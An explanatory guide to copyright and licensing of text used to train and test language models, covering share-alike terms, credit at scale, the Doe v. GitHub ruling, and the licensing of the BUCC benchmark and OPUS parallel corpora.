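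Under the cautious approach that Creative Commons describes, developers who publicly share models or outputs based on share-alike content should use the same licence as the original works. For model weights, this would place a condition meant to keep work open on the developers who are already the most open. It would apply to a laboratory that publishes its weights for anyone to download, but not to the weights of a company that only sells access to its model through a website.

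Szkalej and Senftleben also propose a way to extend share-alike to models by contract:

1. The rights holder reserves the right to mine the text under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, so a company needs permission to copy it for training.
2. The rights holder gives that permission in a purpose-built licence. In return, the developer promises to release the model on share-alike terms.
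3. The developer requires anyone who receives the model to accept the same terms and to pass them on to end users.

Under this scheme, the duty would come from the contract, so it would apply whether or not the weights contain any protected text. But the scheme needs the new licence in step 2, because an author who reserves mining rights and leaves the text under plain BY-SA 4.0 gains very little. BY-SA already lets a company copy the text privately for any purpose. The new terms also couldn't replace permission already given, since Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. Universities could still mine the text for research under Article 3, which does not let rightholders opt out.

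Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Wikipedia's editors keep the rights in what they write rather than transferring them to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Making the reservation would therefore also mean organising a very large number of volunteers, many of them anonymous. Szkalej and Senftleben accept that developers may choose other training material.

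For now, a developer has a good argument that share-alike doesn't extend to a model that contains none of the protected text, but a much weaker one if the model reproduces that text.

### What a model writes

A chatbot's answer can count as an adaptation more easily than the model's weights can, because the answer is text. Most answers reproduce nothing from the training data that copyright protects. But if an answer contains a recognisable BY-SA paragraph, anyone who publishes the answer has to give credit and follow the share-alike condition, unless an exception such as quotation or parody applies. The EU's text and data mining exceptions don't cover publishing the answer.

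The person who publishes the answer may not know where it came from, but Szkalej and Senftleben doubt that this would be an excuse. They also think the company running the chatbot might share responsibility, by analogy with a case about a media player whose seller had preinstalled links to pirated films. They advise putting share-alike terms into the chatbot's terms of use and making users accept them. That seems disproportionate, since it would burden every user because a few answers copy training text. Blocking answers that match long passages of that text would address the problem more directly.

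A user can also supply the source, as in Luth's example of someone who asks a model to translate a protected work. The translation is an adaptation regardless of what the model learned in training, and if the source is under CC BY, omitting the required credit breaches the licence.

### Credit for millions of works

Anyone who shares a BY text has to keep certain information if the licensor supplied it: the creator's name, a copyright notice, notices about the licence and its disclaimer of warranties, and a link to the source. They also have to identify the licence and indicate any changes. Clause 3(a)(2) of the legal code lets them do this in any way that is reasonable for the medium, for example by linking to a page with the required information.

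This makes credit practical even for a very large dataset. A developer who publishes five million passages can put the credits in a separate table instead of on the dataset card. Each row would cover one passage and list the source address, the author's name where the page gave one, the licence and its version, and any changes. At 200 bytes a row, the table would be about a gigabyte. For Wikipedia, a link to the article provides much of the credit, because the article's history page lists its editors.

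Giving credit only through a list of URLs is riskier. Luth says it is unclear whether the bare URLs in The Pile, a large training collection, satisfy the credit requirement, and notes that people have had to use special tools to find the missing information. A URL doesn't show the licence or whether the text has changed, and it becomes useless if the page disappears.

This information is easiest to record when downloading the text and very hard to reconstruct later. A breach ends the licence automatically, but the licence is restored if the user fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it. After that, the user needs the licensor's express agreement to restore it.

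Creative Commons suggests that credit for a model's training data could be a simple link to the dataset's source. For systems that look up documents before answering, it recommends crediting the particular work beside the answer. The second kind is much more useful to an author, because readers can see it and follow the link. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Luth leaves open whether this summary could count as credit. A summary that names websites and datasets would hardly identify an individual blogger, so a developer shouldn't rely on it for text it also republishes.

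### Doe v. GitHub

The main American case about missing credit concerns computer code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects, many under open-source licences that require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and the licence. GitHub and OpenAI trained the coding assistants Copilot and Codex on this code. A group of anonymous programmers sued because the assistants sometimes produced nearly verbatim copies of their code without the required names and licences.

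The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, by anyone who knows or should know that this will help infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a claim on behalf of many programmers could have been very large.

The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed this claim in 2024. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), he held that the law applies only to identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any. On appeal, the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, urged the court to reject this requirement, arguing that a company could otherwise remove credit on a massive scale and defend itself by showing that its copies differed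 slightly from the originals.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. Miller (2026), who wrote the opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, focused on the act of removal. On the programmers' own account, the assistants write new code that never contained the notices, so they do not remove the notices from an existing copy. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as defeating an attempt to stretch a narrow law.

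The ruling is narrower than its supporters' headlines suggest. Even CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting GitHub, accepts that the ruling is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code. Close similarity between two works can still be evidence that someone removed the notices. The court did not decide whether the assistants infringe copyright or whether their weights are adaptations.

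The programmers had forfeited their other theory, that the defendants removed the notices while preparing the training data, so the judges did not consider it either. This theory is more important for corpus makers, because a script that deletes bylines and licence lines from downloaded articles does remove them from copies of existing works. The people who ran the script could answer that they didn't expect this to help anyone infringe, and that answer is stronger if they kept the deleted information in a separate table.

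Two breach-of-contract claims remain in the case. One alleges that GitHub broke its own terms and policies by selling the programmers' licensed material. The other alleges breach of the open-source licences themselves, so it bears more directly on whether a model must comply with licence conditions. A win on that claim may not carry over to Creative Commons text, because Creative Commons licences do not apply where fair use covers the copying, and a licence such as MIT has no such clause.

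### Why BY-SA and BY-NC-SA texts do not merge

A developer who combines two share-alike texts into one adaptation must satisfy both licences. BY-SA requires the adaptation to carry a licence with the same elements, BY and SA, or one that Creative Commons has named as compatible. BY-NC-SA requires a licence with the elements BY, NC and SA. No licence meets both requirements, because BY-SA requires one that allows commercial use and BY-NC-SA requires one that forbids it.

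Offering the adaptation under both BY-SA and BY-NC-SA wouldn't help. Under clause 2(a)(5), anyone who receives an adaptation also receives an offer from the original author on the terms the adapter chose. If the adapter chose BY-SA, the BY-NC-SA text's author would appear to be offering commercial rights that she had withheld.

The table shows which licence an adaptation of two texts can have if its maker wants to publish it:

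| Texts combined in one adaptation | Licence for the adaptation |
|---|---|
| BY and BY-SA | BY-SA |
| BY and BY-NC-SA | BY-NC-SA |
| BY-NC and BY-NC-SA | BY-NC-SA |
| BY-NC and BY-SA | None |
| BY-SA and BY-NC-SA | None |
| Any text and an ND text | None |

A university can merge a BY-SA text with a BY-NC-SA text for its own non-commercial research and keep the result to itself. The two licences conflict only if it publishes the merged text.

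Texts with conflicting licences can still appear in the same collection. Creative Commons explains that share-alike applies to adaptations, not to "mere aggregations", in which a work appears unmodified next to other material. Version 3.0 of the licences stated expressly that a collection is not an adaptation. According to Creative Commons' *BY NC SA comparison chart* (2012), version 4.0 dropped the definition of a collection because its new definition of an adaptation made it unnecessary.

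Szkalej and Senftleben are less certain about training data. They think a curated dataset may be either adapted material or a technically modified version of the licensed text. A BY-SA passage stays under BY-SA either way, but the dataset maker's additions have to be share-alike only if they form part of an adaptation.

The EU database right creates an exception to the rule on collections. Suppose a Finnish team holds this right in a database that includes all or a substantial part of a French BY-SA database, which the right also protects. Under clause 4(b), the Finnish database, but not its individual contents, then counts as adapted material and has to be BY-SA. If the team also adds most of a protected German database under BY-NC-SA, the combined database can't satisfy both licences. The team can avoid this by publishing the two parts as separate databases. A team in the United States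 normally has no database right, so the clause wouldn't apply to its collection.

### Wikipedia passages with non-commercial questions

Suppose a Dutch university has written 50,000 questions about 10,000 Wikipedia passages and released the questions under BY-NC-SA 4.0. A French laboratory wants to combine them with the passages, which are under BY-SA 4.0, and publish the result as a dataset for fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for a particular task.

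The laboratory should first check whether the questions are adaptations of the passages. "When did the bridge open?" is about a fact and copies nothing that copyright protects. A question that repeats two distinctive sentences from an article might well be an adaptation, in which case the university should have released it under BY-SA. But the university's mistake doesn't put the question under BY-SA. The Wikipedia editors would have a complaint against the university, and the laboratory would still have no permission from the university to use the question commercially.

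If the questions are independent, the laboratory can publish them alongside the passages, either in two files linked by number or in one file with separate columns. The dataset card should list the licence for each:

| Part | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | BY-SA 4.0 | Allowed |
| The university's questions | BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Not allowed |
| The laboratory's database right, if any | BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Not allowed |

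The last row applies if the university has a database right in its questions, because the laboratory has included all of them. The 10,000 passages are a tiny part of Wikipedia, so they don't cause a similar problem. The laboratory should also state that the non-commercial terms don't cover the passages, because BY-SA forbids adding restrictions to them.

The laboratory can't publish a version that turns each passage and its questions into a single dialogue if the dialogue keeps protected wording from both. It could publish the script that creates the dialogues, so that other researchers can run it for non-commercial purposes. Or it could write new questions and license everything under BY-SA.

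A blanket Apache-2.0 label on the combined set would cause problems for others who use it. Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that if a dataset's publisher fails to pass on the share-alike terms, developers who train on the dataset may lack the "lawful access" that the EU mining exceptions require. This could affect many models, since share-alike terms are rarely carried through from dataset to application. The suggestion seems too strict for the Wikipedia passages, because Wikipedia's editors offer a BY-SA licence directly to everyone who receives them, however the dataset is labelled.

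A company that fine-tunes a commercial model on the full set needs an exception for the questions, though it could use the passages freely. The university can train on everything for research. If it wanted to publish the weights and follow Creative Commons' cautious advice, it would have to license them under both BY-SA and BY-NC-SA, which is impossible. It would have to argue that the weights are not an adaptation, or leave out either the passages or the questions.

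### Text under no-derivatives licences

A no-derivatives (ND) licence restricts training much less than its name suggests. Version 4.0, unlike 3.0, allows private adaptations, so a company can clean a BY-ND 4.0 corpus, translate it into Finnish and train a commercial model on the translation, but it can't publish the translation. If the text is under BY-NC-ND, the training must also be non-commercial.

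Creative Commons cautiously advises leaving no-derivatives (ND) text out of training data altogether. This goes well beyond the licence terms and makes sense only for someone who thinks the weights might be an adaptation and plans to publish them. Even then, the main danger is that the model has memorised some of the text.

Publishing a new version of the data is different, and the result depends on what the developer has changed. The table assumes that the developer gives proper credit and that no copyright exception applies:

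| What the developer publishes | BY-SA 4.0 text | BY-ND 4.0 text |
|---|---|---|
| A selection of complete, unchanged posts | Allowed; the posts stay BY-SA | Allowed |
| The posts converted from web pages to plain text | Allowed; the posts stay BY-SA | Allowed |
| Topic labels in a separate file | Allowed; any licence for the labels | Allowed; any licence for the labels |
| The posts with a few spelling errors corrected | Allowed; BY-SA is the safe choice | Probably allowed, but not certain |
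| The posts rewritten in simpler language | Allowed under BY-SA | Not allowed |
| A translation, by a person or a machine | Allowed under BY-SA | Not allowed |
| A script that translates the posts on the user's computer | Allowed; any licence for the script | Allowed; any licence for the script |

It is unclear whether small corrections need permission, because courts would have to decide whether the changes are significant enough, and countries may differ on this. A developer can avoid the question by publishing the original posts with a separate list of corrections. The same method suits annotations, such as grammatical tags or the names of people. If the annotations refer to character positions in the posts, the developer can publish them in their own file and leave the posts unchanged.

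## Corpora with no licence: the case of BUCC

A careful search sometimes finds no licence for a corpus, as with BUCC, a test of finding translations. Its organisers explained in detail how they built it, but their task pages include no terms of use. A developer can therefore work out where the sentences came from and whose permission might be necessary, but has no licence for the corpus as a whole.

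### The task

Machine translation systems learn from parallel corpora, which are scarce for many languages and subjects. Researchers have therefore searched for translated sentences in comparable corpora, which are collections in different languages that cover similar topics but aren't translations of each other, such as the French and English editions of Wikipedia. Earlier programs relied on clues outside the sentences, such as matching dates on news stories or links between Wikipedia articles. The BUCC organisers wanted to test how well a program does without such clues. In the contest announced on BUCC's *Shared task* (2017), each team received a list of English sentences and a list in another language, and had to return the pairs that were translations.

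The score combines two shares. P is the share of the returned pairs that appear on the organisers' answer list, and R is the share of the answer list that the program found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that returned every possible pair would have a perfect R but a P close to zero, so its score would also be close to zero. The best German–English program scored 84% in 2017 and 86% in 2018. BUCC soon also became a standard test outside the contest. The 2018 paper *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining* presents a method that beat the best published BUCC results by more than 10 points and also picked out better training data from German–English web text.

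### Planting translations in Wikipedia

To score a program, the organisers had to know which sentences were translations of each other. Two lists of 400,000 sentences each give 160 billion possible pairs, too many for people to check, so the organisers inserted known translations into ordinary text.

Zweigenbaum, Sharoff and Rapp (2016), in *Towards Preparation of the Second BUCC Shared Task*, tried this with French and English. They split 2014 copies of the two Wikipedias into sentences and took 183,000 sentence pairs from News Commentary, a multilingual collection of opinion articles. For each pair, they used a search engine to look for a similar sentence in each Wikipedia. If both searches found a match, they inserted each sentence of the pair beside its match in the same language. For example, "Enfin, l'Argentine est un cas à part" (finally, Argentina is a special case) ended up after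 a Wikipedia sentence about Argentina signing the Antarctic Treaty. The search succeeded for about 18,000 pairs. The prototype had 1.4 million French and 1.9 million English sentences, with about 17,000 planted pairs.

For the contest itself, the team used Wikipedia text from December 2016 and version 11 of News Commentary, and added German, Russian and Chinese. Zweigenbaum, Sharoff and Rapp (2017), in *Overview of the Second BUCC Shared Task*, give these sizes for the training and test sets:

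| English paired with | Set | Sentences in that language | English sentences | Planted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Training | 413,869 | 399,337 | 9,580 |
| German | Test | 413,884 | 396,534 | 9,550 |
| French | Training | 271,874 | 369,810 | 9,086 |
| French | Test | 276,833 | 373,459 | 9,043 |
| Russian | Training | 460,853 | 558,401 | 14,435 |
| Russian | Test | 457,327 | 566,356 | 14,330 |
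| Chinese | Training | 94,637 | 88,860 | 1,899 |
| Chinese | Test | 91,824 | 90,037 | 1,896 |

Each language also had a small sample set. The 2018 contest reused the sample and training sets, according to BUCC's *Shared task* page for that year. The training sets contain exactly 35,000 planted pairs, or 70,000 of about 2.7 million sentences. The other sentences, more than 97% of the total, come from Wikipedia, and the test measures whether a program can find the planted pairs among them.

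### The Wikipedia sentences

Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, and sentences selected from it keep that licence. This is why linguatools' *Wikipedia comparable corpora*, from the site that supplied the prototype's Wikipedia text, are also under CC BY-SA. The licence still applies to BUCC's Wikipedia sentences, although the task pages don't mention it, so a company can train a commercial model on them.

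BUCC is awkward to republish because it doesn't name the Wikipedia articles its sentences came from. Zweigenbaum, Sharoff and Rapp explain in *A Multilingual Dataset for Evaluating Parallel Sentence Extraction from Comparable Corpora* that they left out all information about the documents so that programs could not use it as a clue. Crediting the articles would therefore mean searching for each sentence in the 2016 copy of Wikipedia. A developer who republishes the full corpus should at least name Wikipedia, the date of the copy and the licence, and mention that the BUCC team removed sentences.

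### The News Commentary sentences

The planted sentences come from Project Syndicate, which supplies articles by politicians, scholars and other public figures to newspapers around the world. It has more than 500 member media outlets, over half of which receive the articles free or at a reduced price. The articles appear in several languages, which makes them useful for training translation systems. WMT, a yearly machine translation workshop, collects them from the web and distributes them as News Commentary.

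WMT (2020) lets people use its data freely for research if they cite the workshop's overview paper. WMT's *Shared Task* (2023) has almost the same wording and, like the 2020 terms, adds "For other uses of the data, you should consult with original owners". WMT thus gives permission only for research and does not present itself as the owner. These terms may not have come with BUCC's copy, because the team downloaded version 11 from the site of another project, CASMACAT. TensorFlow's *news commentary* page, which gives the same source for version 11, lists it as having "No known license".

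The owner's public terms are stricter than WMT's. The November 2022 version of Project Syndicate's *Terms and Conditions* allows people to copy articles only for personal use and requires prior written permission for anything else. University research on millions of sentences is hardly personal use, so WMT's permission goes beyond what Project Syndicate offers the public. WMT may have a private agreement with Project Syndicate, but its task pages mention none. The terms also describe the content as owned by or licensed to Project Syndicate, so some rights may belong to the writers. The original and the translation in each sentence pair may also have different owners.

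Project Syndicate's terms send disputes to courts in New York, where the Genius ruling weakens a contract claim. The claim would also be weaker against a developer who downloaded BUCC without ever visiting Project Syndicate's site, as may often be the case. But the *Texaco* ruling on lost licence fees makes New York a good place for a publisher to bring a copyright claim. A developer could answer that Project Syndicate sells articles to newspapers, not scattered sentences to AI companies.

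It is also unclear how much of the planted text copyright protects. The remark about Argentina is probably too ordinary to qualify, but most of the planted sentences are longer, and in the EU even eleven words can be enough. Nobody could realistically check 35,000 pairs for protection, so it is safer for a developer to assume that many are protected. The scattering of the sentences helps a fair use defence. The search found places for only about a tenth of the sentence pairs in the prototype, so nobody could read BUCC instead of the articles.

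### What the organisers could license

The BUCC team added the list of answers, which consists of pairs of identification numbers, and the arrangement of the files. Copyright probably does not protect the list. The team might have a database right in the whole, which would last until the end of 2032 if they completed and published it in 2017. They could remove the uncertainty about this right with a short notice. HPLT (2023), a project that compiles web text for language models, puts its packaging under CC0 and disclaims ownership of the text. A similar notice for BUCC would not license any of Project Syndicate's sentences.

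The organisers forbade teams to use Wikipedia and News Commentary from other sources, but only because those collections contain the answers, so the ban was a contest rule rather than a licence term. Zweigenbaum and colleagues mention that teams had to register before downloading the training and test sets, so anyone who registered should check what they agreed to.

### Labels on the copies

Most developers now find BUCC through a copy. MTEB's *BitextMining* page lists both of its versions as "License: not specified". The card for *bucc-bitext-mining*, which holds MTEB's files for the newer version, has the label "unknown". Neither label gives permission, but both are more useful than the "mit" label on NewsQA because a developer who sees them knows to keep looking for the terms. A filter that removes only datasets with "nc" in the label would not remove BUCC.

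The rest of the card is less helpful. It lists the dataset as its own source, and it describes the annotation as human, although the BUCC team chose planted pairs because human annotation was impractical. The contest papers are the only reliable way to trace the text.

TensorFlow's *bucc*, a catalogue page for developers who load the data through Google's software, could lead to a more serious mistake. The page has no licence field for the data. It ends with a CC BY 4.0 notice, which covers "the content of this page", meaning the documentation. A hurried reader, or a program that collects licences from web pages, could easily record the corpus as CC BY.

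The Hugging Face version of News Commentary, Helsinki-NLP's *news_commentary*, lists its licence as "unknown". The *parallel corpora* page in CLARIN's European catalogue of language resources lists the Czech–English corpus CzEng 2.0 as CC BY, although News Commentary is one of its sources. CzEng's makers can license their own contribution under CC BY, but a company needs separate permission or a copyright exception to use the commentaries.

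### Gold pairs without Wikipedia

The newer version in MTEB, BUCC.v2, is described as "train split, gold set only". The gold set is the list of correct answers, so this version leaves out sentences that have no partner on that list. The licensing question is whether any of the remaining sentences come from Wikipedia.

The BUCC answer list contains only the sentence pairs that the team inserted, according to both the 2017 overview by Zweigenbaum and colleagues and their later paper on the dataset, which says the list "only accounts for artificially inserted parallel sentences". Wikipedia also contains some natural translations, even though the team never put two linked articles in the same set. A French speaker checked 60 pairs that the most precise program had returned but that were not on the answer list, and judged three to five of them to be perfect translations. The team estimated that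 such natural pairs made up less than 5% of all the translations in the French–English test set, and did not add them to the list.

All the text in BUCC.v2 should therefore come from News Commentary, so Wikipedia's share-alike terms no longer apply. This makes the legal position worse, because the only openly licensed text is gone. TensorFlow's copy has the same problem. Its 9,580 German–English examples match the planted pairs in the 2017 training set, and each contains only a sentence and its translation. The older version in MTEB lacks the words "gold set only", so a developer should assume it includes Wikipedia text until a check of the files shows otherwise.

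### Four ways to handle an unlicensed corpus

A company can ask a corpus's makers what it may do with the text. This takes little effort and can settle the matter if the makers wrote the text themselves. BUCC's organisers could clarify their own rights, but permission for the planted sentences would have to come from Project Syndicate, which invites publishers to contact it about its content. The request should name the corpus version and the languages, and say whether the company wants to train, test or republish, since permission to test doesn't cover the other two. It should also ask whether Project Syndicate can grant rights on behalf of its writers and translators.

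Some companies avoid asking for permission because they fear that a refusal will hurt them in court. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a refusal does not count against fair use.

Documentation can show whom to ask, but the makers of a corpus often haven't written any. Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues (2020) knew of no completed datasheet for any machine translation dataset, so in *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* they wrote one for a later version of News Commentary, as outside users. They dropped most questions about how the makers had collected the data, since outsiders could rarely answer them.

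**Relying on an exception** needs nobody's cooperation, and for a university in the EU it may be the best choice. A company in the EU has more to check, starting with whether Project Syndicate has reserved the right to mine its site. The 2022 terms don't mention mining or AI, and a Hamburg court did not accept a similarly general ban as a reservation, but the terms may have changed since. Lawful access is also a difficulty, because part of Project Syndicate's site is for subscribers and BUCC doesn't identify which sentences came from free articles.

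A developer can rebuild the corpus from licensed text, which takes more work but removes the licensing problem. This approach suits BUCC unusually well because the organisers published their method. It requires Wikipedia text, a licensed set of translated sentences, a search engine and limits on sentence length. MTEB lists several possible replacements for News Commentary, including FLORES under CC BY-SA 4.0 and Tatoeba under CC BY 2.0. The developer could insert either one into Wikipedia text and publish the result under CC BY-SA.

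The replacement sentences must also resemble the text around them, or a program could spot them by style without comparing meanings. The BUCC team matched sentence lengths, removed odd punctuation and found that News Commentary's topics were very close to Wikipedia's. A developer should also trace where the replacements come from before using them. MTEB labels NTREX, a set of translated news, as CC BY-SA 4.0, but somebody owns the original English news text too.

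**Leaving the corpus out** is the safest choice, and often the cheapest if other data can do the same job. The disadvantage is greatest for a popular benchmark, because a company that skips it can't compare its result with published scores. MTEB's multilingual benchmark includes BUCC.v2, so a company that omits it has to report that its average covers fewer tasks.

### Training on BUCC, or testing with it

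BUCC is better left out of training data. It has only 35,000 training pairs, and a developer willing to accept the legal risk of News Commentary can get far more from the original. OPUS's *News-Commentary v16*, for example, has about 300,000 German–English pairs, also without a licence. A developer who wants the Wikipedia sentences can download them from Wikipedia, with the article names that BUCC removed. Training a model on BUCC's answers would also make BUCC useless for testing that model.

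If a company needs these particular commentaries to train a commercial translation system, it should ask Project Syndicate for permission. The company could rely on fair use instead, but because Project Syndicate sells licences, it would be harder to argue that the training doesn't harm the market than it would be for blog posts that nobody sells.

Testing a model on the text is much less risky than training on it, because none of the text goes into the model. WMT's wording also covers a university that tests for research, though it is unclear how much legal weight that permission carries. A company has no licence to run the same test and would need a copyright exception, although Project Syndicate would struggle to show that an unpublished test score had lost it a sale.

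Before taking that small risk, the company should check whether its model was trained on News Commentary, perhaps as part of a larger collection such as CzEng. If it was, the score may partly reflect sentence pairs from the training data, which is why the organisers banned News Commentary from the contest. A rebuilt test with new sentences would then be more informative than BUCC, as well as easier to license.

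## Collections with mixed terms: the case of OPUS

BUCC takes its text from two sources, so a developer can quickly check the terms of both. OPUS, the collection of parallel corpora that Jörg Tiedemann founded, contains more than a hundred corpora, each with its own source and either its own terms or none. A company that trains a translation model on all the English–Finnish data in OPUS mixes EU laws, film subtitles, software menus and text from a very large number of websites.

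### What OPUS is

Tiedemann's group at the University of Helsinki runs OPUS, and CSC, Finland's computing centre for research, hosts it. *The Open Parallel Corpus* lists EU and Nordic research programmes among OPUS's supporters. In November 2026, the OPUS front page showed a total of 102,878,590,853 sentence pairs in 1,038 languages.

No single licence covers OPUS, which supplies its data "as-is", without warranties. The maintainers state on the pages for its largest corpora that they own none of the text and offer only files they believe they are free to redistribute. That belief concerns their own right to redistribute the files and does not give downloaders a licence.

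The number of pairs in OPUS overstates the amount of text, because OPUS aligns every language in a corpus with every other (Tiedemann, Aulamo and colleagues, 2023, *Democratizing neural machine translation with OPUS-MT*). A menu item in 50 languages therefore gives 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. OPUS gets 1.7 billion pairs from the 58 million sentence fragments that TensorFlow's *opus gnome* lists for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux.

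The front page also seems to count some sentence pairs more than once. The language pairs listed on the OPUS page for ParaCrawl, a corpus of web text, add up to about 1.5 billion sentence pairs, but the front page gives 4.6 billion. The latest release of HPLT, another web corpus, should have roughly 400 million pairs, but the front page gives 2.2 billion. The front page probably adds up several releases or file formats. The percentages below use its figures, so they are approximate.

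### The ten largest corpora

Ten corpora make up 84% of the pairs:

| Corpus | Share | Source text | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles | 26.48% | Film and TV subtitles | None, but a request for a link |
| NLLB | 22.10% | Mostly web pages | ODC-By, plus the sources' own terms |
| CCMatrix | 16.61% | Web pages | None |
| ParaCrawl | 4.50% | Web pages | CC0 |
| CCAligned | 3.05% | Web pages | None, but the makers claim no rights |
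| MultiParaCrawl | 2.74% | Web pages | CC0 |
| MultiHPLT | 2.59% | Web pages | Probably CC0, like HPLT |
| MultiCCAligned | 2.34% | Web pages | Probably the same as CCAligned |
| HPLT | 2.10% | Web pages | CC0 |
| GNOME | 1.61% | Software messages | None known |
| Total | 84.12% | | |

The three "Multi" corpora contain no new text. According to OPUS's *MultiParaCrawl v9b*, the maintainers made that corpus by pivoting through English, so a Finnish and a Ukrainian sentence that are both paired with the same English sentence become a Finnish–Ukrainian pair.

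**OpenSubtitles** is the largest corpus and has the weakest legal basis. *OpenSubtitles2024* (Tiedemann and Luo, 2026) describes the latest edition, which has 7.7 million subtitle files in 92 languages and language variants, contributed by users of OpenSubtitles.org. On its *OpenSubtitles* page, OPUS gives no licence but asks users of the corpus to link to the website, because Tiedemann promised the site's operators that they would.

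The website's operators could not license the subtitles. Film dialogue belongs to the film's writers or producers, and a translated subtitle is an adaptation of it, so a volunteer who translates it without permission has no right to license the translation. In 2017 an Amsterdam court ruled against a group of Dutch volunteer subtitlers who had asked it to declare their work lawful. The EU exceptions for text and data mining may not help either, because they require lawful access, and a court may decide that downloading an unauthorised subtitle file from an open website doesn't qualify. In the United States, a fair use defence would face the same kind of objection as one for pirated books, though a list of single lines is a poor substitute for a film, which favours the defence.

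A small part of the OpenSubtitles material does carry a licence. Tiedemann and Luo held back the subtitles of films and episodes from 2024 to test translation systems, and their *OpenSubtitles2024 Bilingual Benchmark* offers them under ODC-By, a database licence that requires credit. The dataset card, however, disclaims ownership of the subtitles. A developer who applied the test set's licence to the whole OpenSubtitles corpus would wrongly treat a quarter of OPUS as cleared for use.

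The NLLB corpus is named after Meta's translation project No Language Left Behind. Meta published only metadata about the sentence pairs it had found, and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) used that metadata to rebuild the text. OPUS's *NLLB* (2023) lists the licence as ODC-By, and AllenAI's *Dataset Card for No Language Left Behind* adds that users are "also bound" by the terms of the original sources.

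That addition is hard to comply with. The card's example is a pair in Acehnese and Balinese, two languages of Indonesia. The web address for the Balinese half leads to a verse of Deuteronomy in an online Bible. The Acehnese half comes from a ParaCrawl file and has no address, so nobody can look up its terms. According to the card, the data also includes test sets from other datasets, such as XL-Sum, a collection of BBC news summaries that its makers released under CC BY-NC-SA.

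The OPUS page for CCMatrix gives no licence terms, and a copy on Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for CCMatrix v1*, lists its licence as "unknown". Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019) introduced the method behind CCMatrix at Facebook. They searched 32.7 billion sentences from Common Crawl and found 4.5 billion pairs of translated sentences in 38 languages. Because the search compares sentences from anywhere on the web, the two sentences in a pair can come from unrelated websites with different owners.

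CCAligned, by contrast, pairs web pages whose addresses contain corresponding language codes, according to its OPUS page. The two pages in a pair will then often have the same owner, so a company checking for a reservation of mining rights has only one website to look at.

### Packaging licences

Web corpora such as ParaCrawl and HPLT have CC0 labels, although their compilers wrote none of the sentences. The label is a packaging licence, which covers only what the compilers added, as HPLT's terms make clear. The HPLT page on OPUS shows the CC0 label and, further down, the usual disclaimer of ownership. Similarly, ODC-By does not cover copyright in the individual items of a database.

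A packaging licence is still useful in Europe, where the compilers may hold a database right. CC0 waives that right and any copyright in the selection, even for a company that extracts the whole corpus and sells the result.

A corpus's licence label cannot give permission to use the corpus's sentences. Suppose a Finnish hotel describes its rooms in Finnish and English and reserves its text and data mining rights in robots.txt. If ParaCrawl contains the two descriptions, the hotel still owns them and its reservation still stands. HPLT tells users that they are responsible for complying with the EU's 2019 copyright directive and data protection law, though its newer releases drop pages that robots.txt closes to crawlers.

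CC0 from a compiler gives a developer fewer rights to the text itself than CC BY-NC from the writers would, because the writers' licence at least allows non-commercial copying. A program that sorts datasets by label would rank the CC0 dataset as more permissive.

The statement for CCAligned is worded differently. Both on OPUS and on their own page, *CCAligned*, the makers say they make "no claims of intellectual property" on their preparation work. This states their position and is not a formal waiver, but it would be hard for them to sue anyone after it. The lack of a formal waiver matters little if the makers were an American company with no European database right to give up.

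### Takedown notices

Rights holders who find their text in OPUS can ask the maintainers to remove it. They have to identify themselves, the work and the place where it appears. The maintainers promise to remove the affected sources from the next release if the request is legitimate.

Removing material on request is a reasonable courtesy, but it gives a developer no permission. A film studio that hasn't complained may not have searched the millions of subtitle files. Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Platforms such as YouTube use a similar procedure to avoid liability for what their users upload, but OPUS selects its corpora itself, so that protection may not extend to it.

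A developer can prepare for removals by storing each corpus separately with its release number. If OPUS withdraws a corpus, the developer can then delete it without rebuilding everything else.

### Smaller corpora

Some of the smaller corpora have much clearer terms. DGT, with 1.4 billion pairs, consists of EU legislation translated by the European Commission, whose policy allows commercial reuse with credit. The European Parliament's legal notice allows reuse of its text on similar conditions, though the text is not in the public domain. Universitat Politècnica de València (2021) shows how to document such material in Europarl-ASR, a corpus of parliamentary speeches. It quotes the Parliament's notice, keeps text from the older Europarl corpus under that corpus's terms, and puts only its own additions under CC BY 4.0.

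Some public-sector corpora have an ordinary licence for the whole file. For example, OPUS's *ELRA-W0301* (2020), an English–Polish version of the letter of rights that police give to people they arrest, is licensed under CC BY 4.0.

Labels on software text are less reliable. Helsinki-NLP's *opus_gnome* lists the licence for GNOME's messages as "unknown", although translators of free software normally release their files under the program's licence, which usually allows commercial use. The OPUS page for KDE4, which contains messages from a rival desktop environment, gives no licence, but *OPUS Localization Corpus* (Tiedemann, 2025) announces a version under MIT. KDE's developers and translators wrote those messages, mostly under other licences, so an MIT label from Helsinki can cover only the packaging. In practice the risk is small, because nobody holds copyright in short phrases such as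 "Save as".

The four corpora of TED talks together contain about 240 million pairs, or 0.23% of OPUS. TED publishes its talks under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, so a company needs an exception to train on them, and nobody may publish a simplified or newly translated version.

XLEnt pairs the names of people, places and organisations across languages. Its licence file refers users to the licences of its original sources, CCAligned, CCMatrix and WikiMatrix, but CCMatrix has no published licence. Copyright doesn't protect names, so a company could probably use most of XLEnt without a licence.

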